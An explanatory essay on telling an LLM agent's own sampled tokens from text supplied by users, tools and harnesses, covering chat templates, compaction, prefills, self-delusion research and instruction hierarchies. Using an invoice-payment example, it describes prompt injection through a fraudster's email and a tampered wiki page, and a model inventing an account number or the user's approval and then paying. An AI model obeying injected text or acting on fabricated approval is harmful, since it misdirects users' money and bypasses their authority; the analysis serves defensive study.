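# Who produced each token: telling a language model agent's own output from what its environment supplied

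## How an agent's context is assembled, and three questions to ask of a token

A language model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. It might search files, read email, run code or send payments, and it uses each result to decide what to do next. The model works entirely from one long sequence of text, called the context. It contains the user's request, the model's earlier reasoning, the commands the model issued, their results, and a lot of text that software inserted automatically.

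Several practical problems depend on knowing which process put each piece of text in an agent's context. An agent can mistake a stranger's sentence for its user's order. Training should teach a model from its own choices, not from the contents of a web page it opened. And after an agent makes a bad payment, somebody will want to know where the account number came from.

### From messages to tokens

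A language model handles text as tokens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of text fragments. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, in which the reply "4." becomes three integers: 19 for the digit, 13 for the full stop, and 151645 for a special token that closes the turn.

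The model produces such a reply one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it computes a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every entry in the vocabulary. The software draws one entry according to those probabilities (this is sampling), appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. It stops when the model emits a token that marks the end of the reply. Once drawn, a token is an integer like every other token in the sequence.

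A bare sequence of integers doesn't show who is speaking or where turns begin, so a chat template adds this information. The template is a small piece of code that takes a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and renders them as a single string. It inserts special markers, called role tags, that label stretches of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool output. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model is still only continuing a sequence. It compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use completely different markers; with the wrong ones, either model would perform drastically worse. The template usually ends the prompt with the tag that opens an assistant turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

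This system of role tags developed piecemeal. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces it to the GPT-3 period around 2020, when people typed "User" and "Assistant" into their prompts because the model's training data contained dialogues in that format. With ChatGPT, these labels became tags that software inserts and users cannot change. Developers later added tags for tool results and private reasoning, each to meet an immediate engineering need.

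A current example is the harmony format, which OpenAI documents for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its five roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Token 200006 begins a message and 200007 ends it, while 200012 marks a tool call, at which point the software should stop sampling. Assistant messages also carry a channel, which separates the chain of thought (reasoning the model writes for its own later use before it answers or acts) from tool calls and from the answer the user sees. The software writes the marker and the word "assistant" that open the reply, but the model emits both itself when it moves from its reasoning to its answer, so the same tags can come from either source.

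### The agent loop

The harness is the software that assembles the context, runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model. Bolin's description of Codex gives the usual cycle. The harness sends the prompt, and the model generates tokens until it produces either a message for the user or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the harness parses and executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user.

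Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, and unless something has forced a change, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The model therefore receives its own earlier reasoning as input, alongside the tool results. Apart from what training fixed in its weights, this prompt is the model's only memory of the task. As Ye and colleagues write, "If you edit the string, you edit the model's reality."

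The harness also adds text of its own. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of file permissions under the developer role. It then inserts a message that gives the working directory and the name of the user's command shell, and puts it under the user role even though the user didn't type it.

A short invented run will serve as the standing example. The last four digits of the account stand in for the full number.

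1. The harness writes the system text and describes three tools. One reads email, one looks up purchase orders, and pay(amount, account) sends money.
2. The user types a request: pay the supplier's invoice if it matches the order.
3. The model samples a line of reasoning, to the effect that the invoice should be in the inbox, and a call to the email tool.
4. The email tool returns a message that gives the amount, $1,240, and a bank account ending 9902.
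5. The model samples a call to look up the order.
6. The order tool returns a record for $1,240. There is no bank account in the record.
7. The context is now close to its maximum length, so the harness asks the model for a summary. The model writes that the invoice matches the order and that $1,240 is due to the account ending 9902. The harness deletes steps 3 to 6 and puts the summary in their place.
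8. The model samples pay(1240, 9902), and the harness executes the call.

Step 7 is compaction, which replaces a long stretch of context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. Long-running agents do this routinely.

### Three questions about 9902

The model emitted the digits 9902 in the final call. It computed the probabilities from which the software drew those tokens, and nothing else wrote into that call.

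The content origin of the digits is the email, whose sender chose them. By step 8 the email is no longer in the context, so the model could only have copied the digits from its own summary, where it had put them after reading the email.

Whose authority covers them? The user asked for a payment on a condition. The order confirms the amount, so the request plainly covers the 1240. It covers the 9902 less securely, because the order doesn't include an account. The user wanted the supplier paid and presumably would have accepted a genuine email from the supplier as sufficient evidence of its account, so the authority extends only to an account supported by such an email.

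Small changes to the example make the answers to the three questions diverge. If a fraudster had sent the email, the model would still have emitted the digits in step 8, but their content would have come from the fraudster, and the user's request would not cover them at all. If the user had typed the account number into the request, the model would still have emitted the digits, but the user would have supplied them and would fully endorse them. The source of the amount is harder to determine, because both the email and the order contain the figure 1240, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which one the model drew on for its summary.

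People who ask who is "accountable" for an agent's output may be asking any of the three questions. An investigator tracing the fraud wants to know who sent the email. A lawyer may care more about whether the user's instruction extended to that account, and an engineer training the model needs to know which tokens the model chose. Each can get a correct answer without answering the others' questions. From here on, *producer* means only the process that put a token into the context: the model by sampling, the user, a tool, or the harness. In step 4, the producer of the digits is the email tool, although the harness appended them and a person wrote the email.

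Security problems start with authority. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that gets a model to follow it as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. If the email had told the agent to forward the inbox to another address, and the agent had complied, that would be a clear case. The fraudster's account number is harder to classify because it causes harm without giving an instruction.

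### When the producer is unclear

Engineers who train models have two terms for part of this. A token is on-policy if the model in question sampled it in the current run, and off-policy if it came from any other source. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where the model should learn only from the exact tokens it sampled. Most tokens in the invoice run are easy to sort this way, but several ordinary practices produce tokens that are harder to sort.

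A prefill is text placed in the model's own turn that the model did not generate there. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, a developer who wants an answer in JSON, a structured data format, writes the opening characters of the answer and has the model continue from them. The same function can fill in the start of the model's reasoning. The prefill and the model's continuation then sit under one assistant tag, with no mark between them. Anthropic used to recommend the technique to users of its Claude models for skipping preambles or holding a character in role-play. With its current model, a prefilled assistant message returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the software can write anything into any turn.

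Output grammars blur the line inside a single token. A harness often needs tool calls in a strict format, so it restricts what the model may emit. In the usual method, which *GrammarRL* (2026) sets out, the software removes every token that the grammar forbids at that position and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, each token v in A gets the new probability

q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A,

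and every other token gets zero. Say the grammar allows two tokens, to which the model had given probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. They become 0.75 and 0.25, and the 0.96 that the model had put elsewhere disappears. The model still made a choice of sorts. If A has only one member, its probability is 1 whatever the model computed, and there was no choice to make.

Some software appends text without running the model wherever the grammar leaves only one continuation, a technique that *XGrammar* (2024) calls jump-forward decoding. In pay(1240, 9902), a grammar might force the brackets and the comma and leave the digits to the model. Software can log which tokens the grammar forced, but the log needs a rule for tokens that a model also predicted. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) presents a system for speeding up generation in which a drafter, a predictor that takes little compute, proposes several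 tokens ahead without access to the grammar. When a proposed token matches the one the grammar forces, the system keeps it and labels it as the grammar's. That convention is sensible for speeding up generation, but it is close to arbitrary as a record of who produced the token, because the drafter and the grammar both did.

Edited history is more common than it sounds. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that clears old tool results and reasoning from the conversation before the prompt reaches Claude. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to drop the chain of thought from earlier turns once the model has given its final answer. It also tells them to replace token 200002, which the model generates to end its answer, with 200007 in the history, so each stored reply ends with a token that the model did not sample there.

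Deleting text doesn't change who produced the remaining tokens, though the model sampled them after words that are no longer there. Rewriting is worse, because a developer can change a sentence in an assistant turn and the turn will still be tagged as the assistant's. Anthropic now guards against part of this. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that newer Anthropic models tie each block of reasoning to everything before it. On Claude Fable 5.2, a request that alters an earlier message and then sends back the later reasoning gets an error by default. The check protects only the reasoning blocks, so a developer who leaves them out can still edit the rest.

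The summary in step 7 also has a mixed origin. The model sampled it at the harness's request, and the harness then put it into a context where the model had never written it. Its label in that context depends on the product. An early version of Codex used the assistant message containing the summary as the new input. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers who write their own summarizer for Claude send the result back as a message of their own. The compaction item that OpenAI's servers now return is encrypted and not meant for human readers, so a developer could not find 9902 by reading it. For training, Hugging Face advises counting everything up to and including the summary as prompt.

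The term "the model" can be ambiguous when a token comes from another agent's report. An agent can start a subagent to handle part of a task, and in the arrangement that Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes, only the subagent's final message reaches the parent. The same model may have sampled that message, but from a different context, perhaps after reading dozens of files that the parent never saw. Since the parent's run did not sample the message and received it as tool output, it seems right to treat the tool as the producer. The harness may also add a few characters. If a line of the report begins with the word "Human" or "Assistant" and a colon, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inserts a backslash before the colon so that the line cannot imitate the start of a new turn.

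The parent agent writes the subagent's assignment, which takes the place of a person's request. A model can therefore, by design, write what amounts to a user turn. The user tag is a poor guide to whether a person wrote the text under it. Codex puts its note about the working directory under that tag, and Qwen2.5's template wraps tool results in a user turn, with an inner tag marking them as tool responses.

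The same thing can happen by accident. Ye and colleagues report a known pattern in which Claude generates text in its own turn that sounds like a user command, then treats it as a real one in later turns. This happens even though the harness correctly places the text under the assistant tag. Between steps 7 and 8 of the invoice run, the model could sample a line such as "yes, go ahead and pay" and then mistake it for the user's approval.

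## Why an agent must not treat its own actions as evidence

A stray "yes, go ahead and pay" causes harm when the model later attributes the line to the user. But an agent can go wrong even when it knows who wrote each line. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Shaking the foundations*. A model that learns to predict people learns, correctly, to treat their actions as evidence of what they know. When the model chooses the actions itself, they no longer provide that evidence. If it still treats them as evidence, it becomes certain of things it never found out. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and it can happen without an attacker or a misplaced tag.

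### Seeing a sprinkler on and turning it on

The argument rests on a distinction from causal statistics, which *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains with a lawn sprinkler. The time of year affects both how much it rains and how long the sprinkler runs, and both rain and the sprinkler make the pavement slippery. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running for a long time can infer that the season is probably dry. A farmer who has just turned it on as an experiment can't infer anything about the season from that, though both people can expect the pavement to be slippery.

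The passer-by conditions on d, how long the sprinkler runs, while the farmer intervenes on d, which statisticians write as do(d). If t is the time of year, r is rain and s is slipperiness, the joint distribution is p(t) · p(d | t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r). The distribution under the farmer's intervention leaves out only p(d | t), the factor for how the running time normally depends on the season.

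### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues apply this to a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the number of the box that the player opens, and o the outcome, +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. An expert who knows θ always opens the right box. The joint distribution is

P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

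Here P(θ) is 1/2 for each box. P(a | θ) and P(o = +1 | θ, a) are both 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise.

Now train a model on records of the expert's games that contain the choices and outcomes but leave out θ. As a predictor it is flawless. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

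So the model predicts a prize with probability 1, and it is right every time.

Now suppose the model chooses a box itself. It doesn't observe θ, so it samples from P(a), which gives each box probability 1/2. If it draws box 1 and conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, it predicts a prize with probability 1. It would make the same prediction for box 2, but it will find a frog half the time.

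Intervening gives the right answer. The coin toss had the same probability whichever box held the prize, so it cancels, and P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) stays at 1/2. The prediction for the outcome is then

P(o = +1 | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Once the box is open, the outcome counts as evidence either way. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the two updates are:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

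Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second line lacks P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have made this choice, because an agent can learn from the results of its action but not from having chosen it.

The same problem arises when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the expert opens the right box 90% of the time. Conditioning on a = 1 now gives a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 that the prize is in box 1, while intervening still gives 0.5. The 0.9 would be correct if the expert had chosen the box, but the player chose it at random. If box 1 turns out to contain a frog, both formulas make it certain that the prize is in box 2, so the delusion lasts only one step here. How much harm it does depends on what the agent does before it sees such a clear outcome, and on whether it ever sees one.

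Ortega and colleagues compare the intervention to the efference copy in the nervous system. The motor system sends the senses a copy of each command, so that people don't mistake their own movements for something from outside, which may be why they can't tickle themselves.

The order of causes also matters, because an action can be evidence about its effects. If the player's choice had determined where the prize went, the choice would be excellent evidence about θ, even under do(a). An agent that has just written a file can conclude that the file contains what it wrote. In the invoice example, the call pay(1240, 9902) is good evidence that someone has attempted a payment, but no evidence that the account is the supplier's.

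### A guess that turns into a fact

For language models, the hidden variable is usually what the writer knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to name a research paper's author without having that information, and happens to sample "Maxwell". The text it continues from now names Maxwell as the author. The people who wrote its training text could mostly check such facts before writing them down, so the model continues as if someone had checked this one. Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model trained on more of the same text would not help, because the prediction is already correct for the people who wrote that text.

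Suppose the email in the invoice example had given the amount but no account, and the model had written in its reasoning that the supplier's account ends in 4417. In a bookkeeper's notes, that line would normally mean the bookkeeper had seen the number somewhere. A model that reads its own note the same way will copy 4417 into the summary at step 7 and pay that account at step 8, even though every token has the correct role tag.

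Ortega and colleagues write out the general case with four words. A user supplies x₁, the model samples x₂, the user supplies x₃, and the model has to predict x₄. With θ standing for whatever the user knows and the model can't see, the model should use

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) is gone, but x₂ still appears in the last factor because the user was replying to it. If the model guesses "Maxwell" and the user answers "right", you need to know the guess to understand the answer.

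*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) made the same point earlier, using the example of a statistician who simulates the next value of a series from her own model. She would never count the simulated value as data, but if the source then responds to that value, she has to remember it to make sense of the response. So to avoid self-delusion, an agent should remember what it said without treating it as evidence.

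### Many turns

Over a longer run the agent should draw its next action from

P(Aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁:ₜ), o₁:ₜ)

where a₁:ₜ and o₁:ₜ are all its actions and observations so far. This turns out to be Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for acting under uncertainty. The agent draws one value of θ according to its current probabilities, does what the expert would do if that value were the true one, observes the result and updates. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes the same procedure as sampling actions directly from the predictive distribution. The do() ensures that only the observations move the probabilities. Ortega and Braun prove that, under mild conditions, an agent of this kind converges to the behaviour of the right expert.

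Without the do(), an agent treats its own actions as evidence and may never learn which action is best. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert in their model is noisy and pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. If it treats the pull as evidence, it multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, against any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The missing reward multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the odds double overall even though the pull failed. An agent that treats the pull as an intervention applies only the factor of 1/3.

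In the simulations, arm 1 was the best and each run lasted twenty rounds. Of three agents that conditioned on their own pulls, one pulled arm 3 nineteen times and collected five rewards, another settled mostly on arm 2, and the third happened to settle on arm 1. The three agents that treated their pulls as interventions each tried at least four arms, and all ended up mostly on arm 1.

### Training a model to make the distinction

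So far we have assumed that the agent knows the full causal model. A neural network only maps text to probabilities, and the string x₁x₂x₃ looks the same whoever produced x₂. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose two training signals for a setting where an expert can see θ but the agent can't.

Training uses a counterfactual signal for actions and a factual signal for observations. The agent gives its probabilities and samples an action aₜ, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals āₜ, the action it would have taken at that point. The agent's loss is −log P(āₜ | past), and the training procedure then discards āₜ without executing it. The environment responds to the agent's own action aₜ with an observation oₜ, for which the loss is the usual −log P(oₜ | past).

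The two-box game shows why this works. In the expert's records, "opened box 1" always comes before a prize. Under the new scheme, the agent opens box 1 on a coin toss and finds a prize half the time, so minimizing the loss moves its prediction to 1/2. Its histories contain only choices made without θ, so there is no false correlation to learn. Ortega and colleagues show in an appendix that the best achievable predictions under this scheme are exactly those with do() around every past action.

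The scheme needs the expert to be present and doesn't work with recordings. Suppose a record starts with the expert opening box 1, but the agent samples box 2. The record doesn't contain what would have happened after the agent's choice. The trainer could switch to a record that starts with box 2, but all of those come from games in which the prize was in box 2, so the delusion would return. Adding more recordings wouldn't fix this. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. It matters for language models because pretraining on web text is learning from recordings of people whose knowledge is mostly hidden.

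Conversation is a further difficulty because either party might produce any given word, so the model has to learn what follows from each word both when it was given and when the model chose it. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating x, a token the model observed, and do(x), a token it produced, as two different symbols. Three binary tokens then have 4³ = 64 possible histories instead of 8. A model can use this distinction only if its input or internal state marks it. Role tags partly do this, as long as nobody puts a prefill or an edited sentence under the assistant tag. Models may also have cues of their own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognize and react to their own generations.

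### How far the argument reaches

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause. If the model can see θ before it acts, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. In the original invoice run, the model copied 9902 from an email it could see, so its own choice of digits could not mislead it at that point. Ortega and colleagues also expect little trouble where observations are rich enough to identify the task. A coding agent that runs the tests after every edit is corrected constantly, while an agent writing a long report from memory gets no correction.

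Compaction violates the derivation's assumption that the agent's memory keeps everything relevant it has observed, because the email is gone after step 7. The model wrote the digits in the summary itself, but they are still evidence about the account because it could read the email at the time. An agent that gave its own words no weight would lose the number. It seems right to weigh each token by the process that produced it. For a coin toss, that weight is the same under every θ and cancels out. For a summary, it is the model's reliability at copying, which is presumably high. Using a human expert's reliability would be a mistake in both cases.

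The same rule helps with reasoning. Reasoning is in one sense an action, since the model sampled it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) includes the reasoning in the action tokens of its training setup. But a chain of thought would be useless if the model could not build on it. If the invoice lists three items at $400 each and $40 for delivery, and the model writes down a total of $1,240, it should use that total when it looks at the order.

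Writing down the sum helps a real model because it can do only so much computation per token and needs the intermediate result. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would gain nothing from it, because the answer already follows from the context. The framework of Ortega and colleagues assumes exact inference, so it doesn't account for this benefit. A derived total deserves about as much trust as the model's arithmetic, while an invented account number shouldn't be trusted at all. But the two can look alike. "The total is $1,240" and "the account ends in 4417" sound equally confident, and the context doesn't record how probable each token was when the model sampled it.

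### What reinforcement learning changes

Ortega and colleagues wrote about models that imitate experts, but today's agents also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Classical reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it treats the action as a setting that selects the distribution of the next observation, not as a random variable that could carry evidence. Practitioners therefore get the intervening formula automatically.

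Pretraining leaves a language model with habits, but reinforcement learning then trains it on runs full of its own choices and rewards it for how they turn out. A model that invents accounts of what happened will lose reward if the training task checks them. Douglas and colleagues prove for a simple setting that retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion. They also tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game and five were random, and the experts in the training data always knew the full code. A small transformer trained on the experts' games learned to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches. The gap between its predictions and the truth, measured as a KL divergence (which is zero when the two agree), was 1.39. After the model was fine-tuned on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, the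 gap fell to 0.18. The model had largely stopped predicting that its guesses would work, though its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The labels showing who produced each token matter. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output is simply added to the next training corpus, learning from it will confirm any delusions it contains. Reinforcement learning helps because it links outputs to their outcomes, but it can correct only the delusions that an outcome exposes. It also covers less than the two teaching signals would, because loss masks usually exclude tool results from training, so the model gets no direct practice at predicting the results of its own actions.

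### Tests on language models

Experiments on language models find much of what the argument predicts. But most of these experiments cannot distinguish self-delusion from a general tendency to follow whatever is in the context, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

In the closest parallel to the slot machine, Schmied and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories in which one action recurred many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, although it still explored too little. Reinforcement learning cut the small model's rate from 70% to 35% on histories with up to ten repetitions, and helped less on longer ones. A random policy generated these histories, so the model was imitating actions it had not taken.

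A model's own errors can similarly lead it to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the models' own earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. One can read this as self-delusion in which the hidden variable is the writer's competence, since mistakes in human text are a sign of more to come. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment doesn't decide between: reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue the text in the most likely way, or it may help that these models' reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in their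 context.

Ordinary conversations have a version of the Maxwell problem. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models attempt a full answer before the user has supplied all the details, and then rely too heavily on the failed attempt. One remedy is to remove the model's earlier replies from the context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. Removing the replies entirely reduced quality to some extent, which fits the statistician's problem, because the user's next message may refer to a removed reply.

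Wrong text from other sources has a similar effect, which suggests that self-delusion doesn't explain all of this. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave models incorrect solutions to competition mathematics problems, mostly written by other models, and told them to check each one before solving the problem afresh. With one wrong draft, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems, while GPT-5's hardly changed on that set and fell from 88% to 82% on another. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect in those tested this way, so knowing that text is wrong evidently doesn't always stop a model from being influenced by it.

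In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model treats its own earlier answer as evidence that the answer is correct. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In most conditions, they also gave it advice from a fictitious second model. Averaged over all conditions, the model changed its mind 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. Without advice, the model never changed an answer it could see, and its confidence was about 0.21 too high, although it had received no new information since the first question. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

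Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. The effect vanished, and the model changed its mind 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So the model used what it was told about who had produced the text, but in the wrong direction. It should have given more weight to another model's answer, which would have been some evidence about the latitude, than to its own earlier answer, which was not evidence at all.

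## Why labelling text as instruction or data does not show who produced it

Kumaran and colleagues told their model who had written an answer, but most labelling of an agent's text is meant to separate instructions, which the model should carry out, from data, which it should only read. Developers and security researchers want this separation, which helps against prompt injection. The labels do not show who produced the text, because different producers can write text that gets the same label, and text from a single producer can need several kinds of treatment.

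### The no-execute bit and its descendants

A computer's memory holds both programs and data as numbers. If attackers can store numbers of their choice in a space meant for data and then get the processor to jump there, the processor runs those numbers as a program. Processors therefore let the operating system mark a region of memory as non-executable, using a no-execute (NX) bit, and do not run anything in a marked region. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) note in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* that all major operating systems have had this protection for more than 20 years.

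Databases had a similar problem in the 1990s, called SQL injection. A web form had a surname field, somebody typed a database command into it, and the program pasted that command into its own query. With a prepared statement, the program sends the query first and the surname separately, so the database never runs the surname as a command.

An NX bit records whether code in a region of memory may be executed, not who wrote it. When a browser runs a web page's script, it may translate the script into machine code, write the code into memory and only then have that memory marked as executable. Marking the memory changes the permission, but the browser is still the program that wrote the code.

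Language models have no equivalent of the NX bit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, points out that a model processes trusted and untrusted text in a single stream of tokens. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare relying on this training to building memory protection on "a probabilistic NX bit". A defence that blocks 99% of forbidden requests still lets through 1%, and an attacker can search for those.

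Zverev and colleagues turned the distinction into something one can measure. They treat a model as a function g that takes two strings, an instruction argument and a data argument, and returns a probability distribution over outputs. Let s be a task, d the data for it, and x a probe, which is a short extra request unrelated to the task. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

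Here D measures how much two distributions differ, the plus sign joins strings together, and E averages over many examples. A model that treated its two arguments as one string would behave the same way wherever the probe was, so it would score 0.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so Zverev and colleagues use a witness, a word that is likely to appear in the output only if the model carries out the probe. In one of their examples, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the witness, "murder", appears in the output, the model has answered the question. Among the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions, the practical score is the share where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are instructions,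 and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are data, its separation score is 20/80, or 25%.

The tested models are now old, but later work has repeatedly found the same trade-off between separation and usefulness. Fine-tuning seven small open models raised their average separation from 37.5% to 95.5%, but cut the share of probes they answered when the probes were given as proper instructions from 67.8% to 50.0%. A better prompt raised GPT-4's separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and made it slightly more useful, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the test set.

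This definition doesn't refer to an author. In the test, the question about crows has the same author in both conditions, and only its position changes, so a model could score 100% without any information about who wrote the text. The definition also covers only models that respond once, so it has no category for an agent's own earlier output, which is neither the user's task nor outside data.

### From two categories to a ranking

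A commercial model takes instructions from its maker, from the developer of an application and from the user, and these can conflict. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to prioritise some types of message over others, an approach they called an instruction hierarchy. The model was based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the hierarchy had three levels. OpenAI's later training set, IH-Challenge, has four levels, ranked from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, the dataset uses simple tasks that a Python script can grade, because the language models that graded the earlier version made mistakes.

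OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about its models' intended behaviour, describes how a model should rank instructions. The model should first collect candidate instructions from the document itself and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. Each candidate gets the rank of the message or section that contains it. The model then drops any candidate that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, that a later message of the same rank has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside other messages have the lowest rank, called "No Authority". An instruction found there counts only if a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to it.

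OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. The company reorganized it around five values, updated the chain of command and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

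Delegation has limits in the new version too. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a model that has to apply the security rules on a company's internal wiki page. The page includes an order to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights. The model should stop and ask, because someone may have tampered with the page.

This scheme is much finer than a split between instruction and data, but it still puts a stranger's email and the model's own reasoning together in the bottom level. These are the two kinds of text an agent most needs to tell apart when deciding what counts as evidence.

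### The same labels with different producers

In one variant of the invoice example, the email gives an amount but no account. During a run, the model samples the line "The supplier's account ends in 4417" in its reasoning, making up the number.

In another run, a clerk has looked up the supplier's account in a signed contract. Her company runs an open-weight model in its own harness, which prefills the same sentence at the same point in the model's reasoning. The sentence's token IDs, the reasoning tag and everything before the sentence are also the same.

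Write x for the tokens in the context, ℓ for their labels and π for their producers. To recover the producers from the context, one would need a function f such that

f(x, ℓ) = π

In these two runs x and ℓ are identical, but π differs for the sentence about 4417. Since f returns the same answer for the same input, it must be wrong about at least one of the runs. More detailed labels would not help unless one of them recorded the producer, and the software that wrote that label would have to get that information from somewhere else.

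Like f, the model receives the same integers in both runs, so it assigns the same probabilities to the next token. It may be able to estimate whether it would have written such a sentence, but a prefill can easily be one it would have written.

The invented number is worthless, so the agent should ask for the real one. The clerk's number is good evidence, and she may also be entitled to choose the account.

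### One producer, several kinds of text

Suppose instead that the email contains the account ending 9902, along with the line "please reply with the order number". After looking up the order, the model writes in its reasoning that the amounts match and the next step is to pay. It also quotes that line from the email. Then it calls pay(1240, 9902). The model sampled both the reasoning, including the quoted line, and the call.

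The agent should normally act on the sentence about the next step, since planning would otherwise be pointless. The quotation is phrased as a command, but the model reported it without necessarily agreeing to it, so the agent still has to decide whether to reply. The digits in the call are not addressed to the model. The harness will pass them to a payment system, so they must be correct and covered by the user's request.

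An agent can't decide which instructions to follow only by checking whether it produced the text they appear in. If it followed every instruction in its own output, an attacker could have a command carried out by getting the agent to quote it. But if the agent treated all its output as passive data, it couldn't carry out a plan.

### Four hard cases in the invoice run

The labels work badly for several kinds of text in the invoice run. The table adds one question to the run. The model asks the user to confirm the account before it pays.

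| Text | Producer | Content origin | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: "the amounts match, so the next step is to pay" | The model | The email, the order record and the user's request | None of its own; the user's request covers the step as long as the step serves it |
| "Please reply with the order number", in the email | The email tool | Whoever sent the email | None of its own; the user's request may cover a reply if the sender is the supplier |
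| Earlier assistant message: "Shall I pay the account ending 9902?" | The model | The email, for the digits | None until the user says yes |
| 9902 in pay(1240, 9902) | The model | The email, by way of the model's summary | The user's request, if a genuine email from the supplier supports the account |

OpenAI's ranking gives none of the four any authority by default. That is defensible, since none comes from a principal (a person or organization entitled to give the agent instructions), but the agent still can't treat all four alike.

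No principal issued the chain of thought, yet it determines most of what the agent does. The best explanation seems to be that a plan gets its authority from the request it serves, which also limits the plan. If the model reasons that the user is in a hurry and decides to skip the order check, that reasoning can't cancel the condition the user set. OpenAI's document likewise forbids the model to let lower-ranking content, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles.

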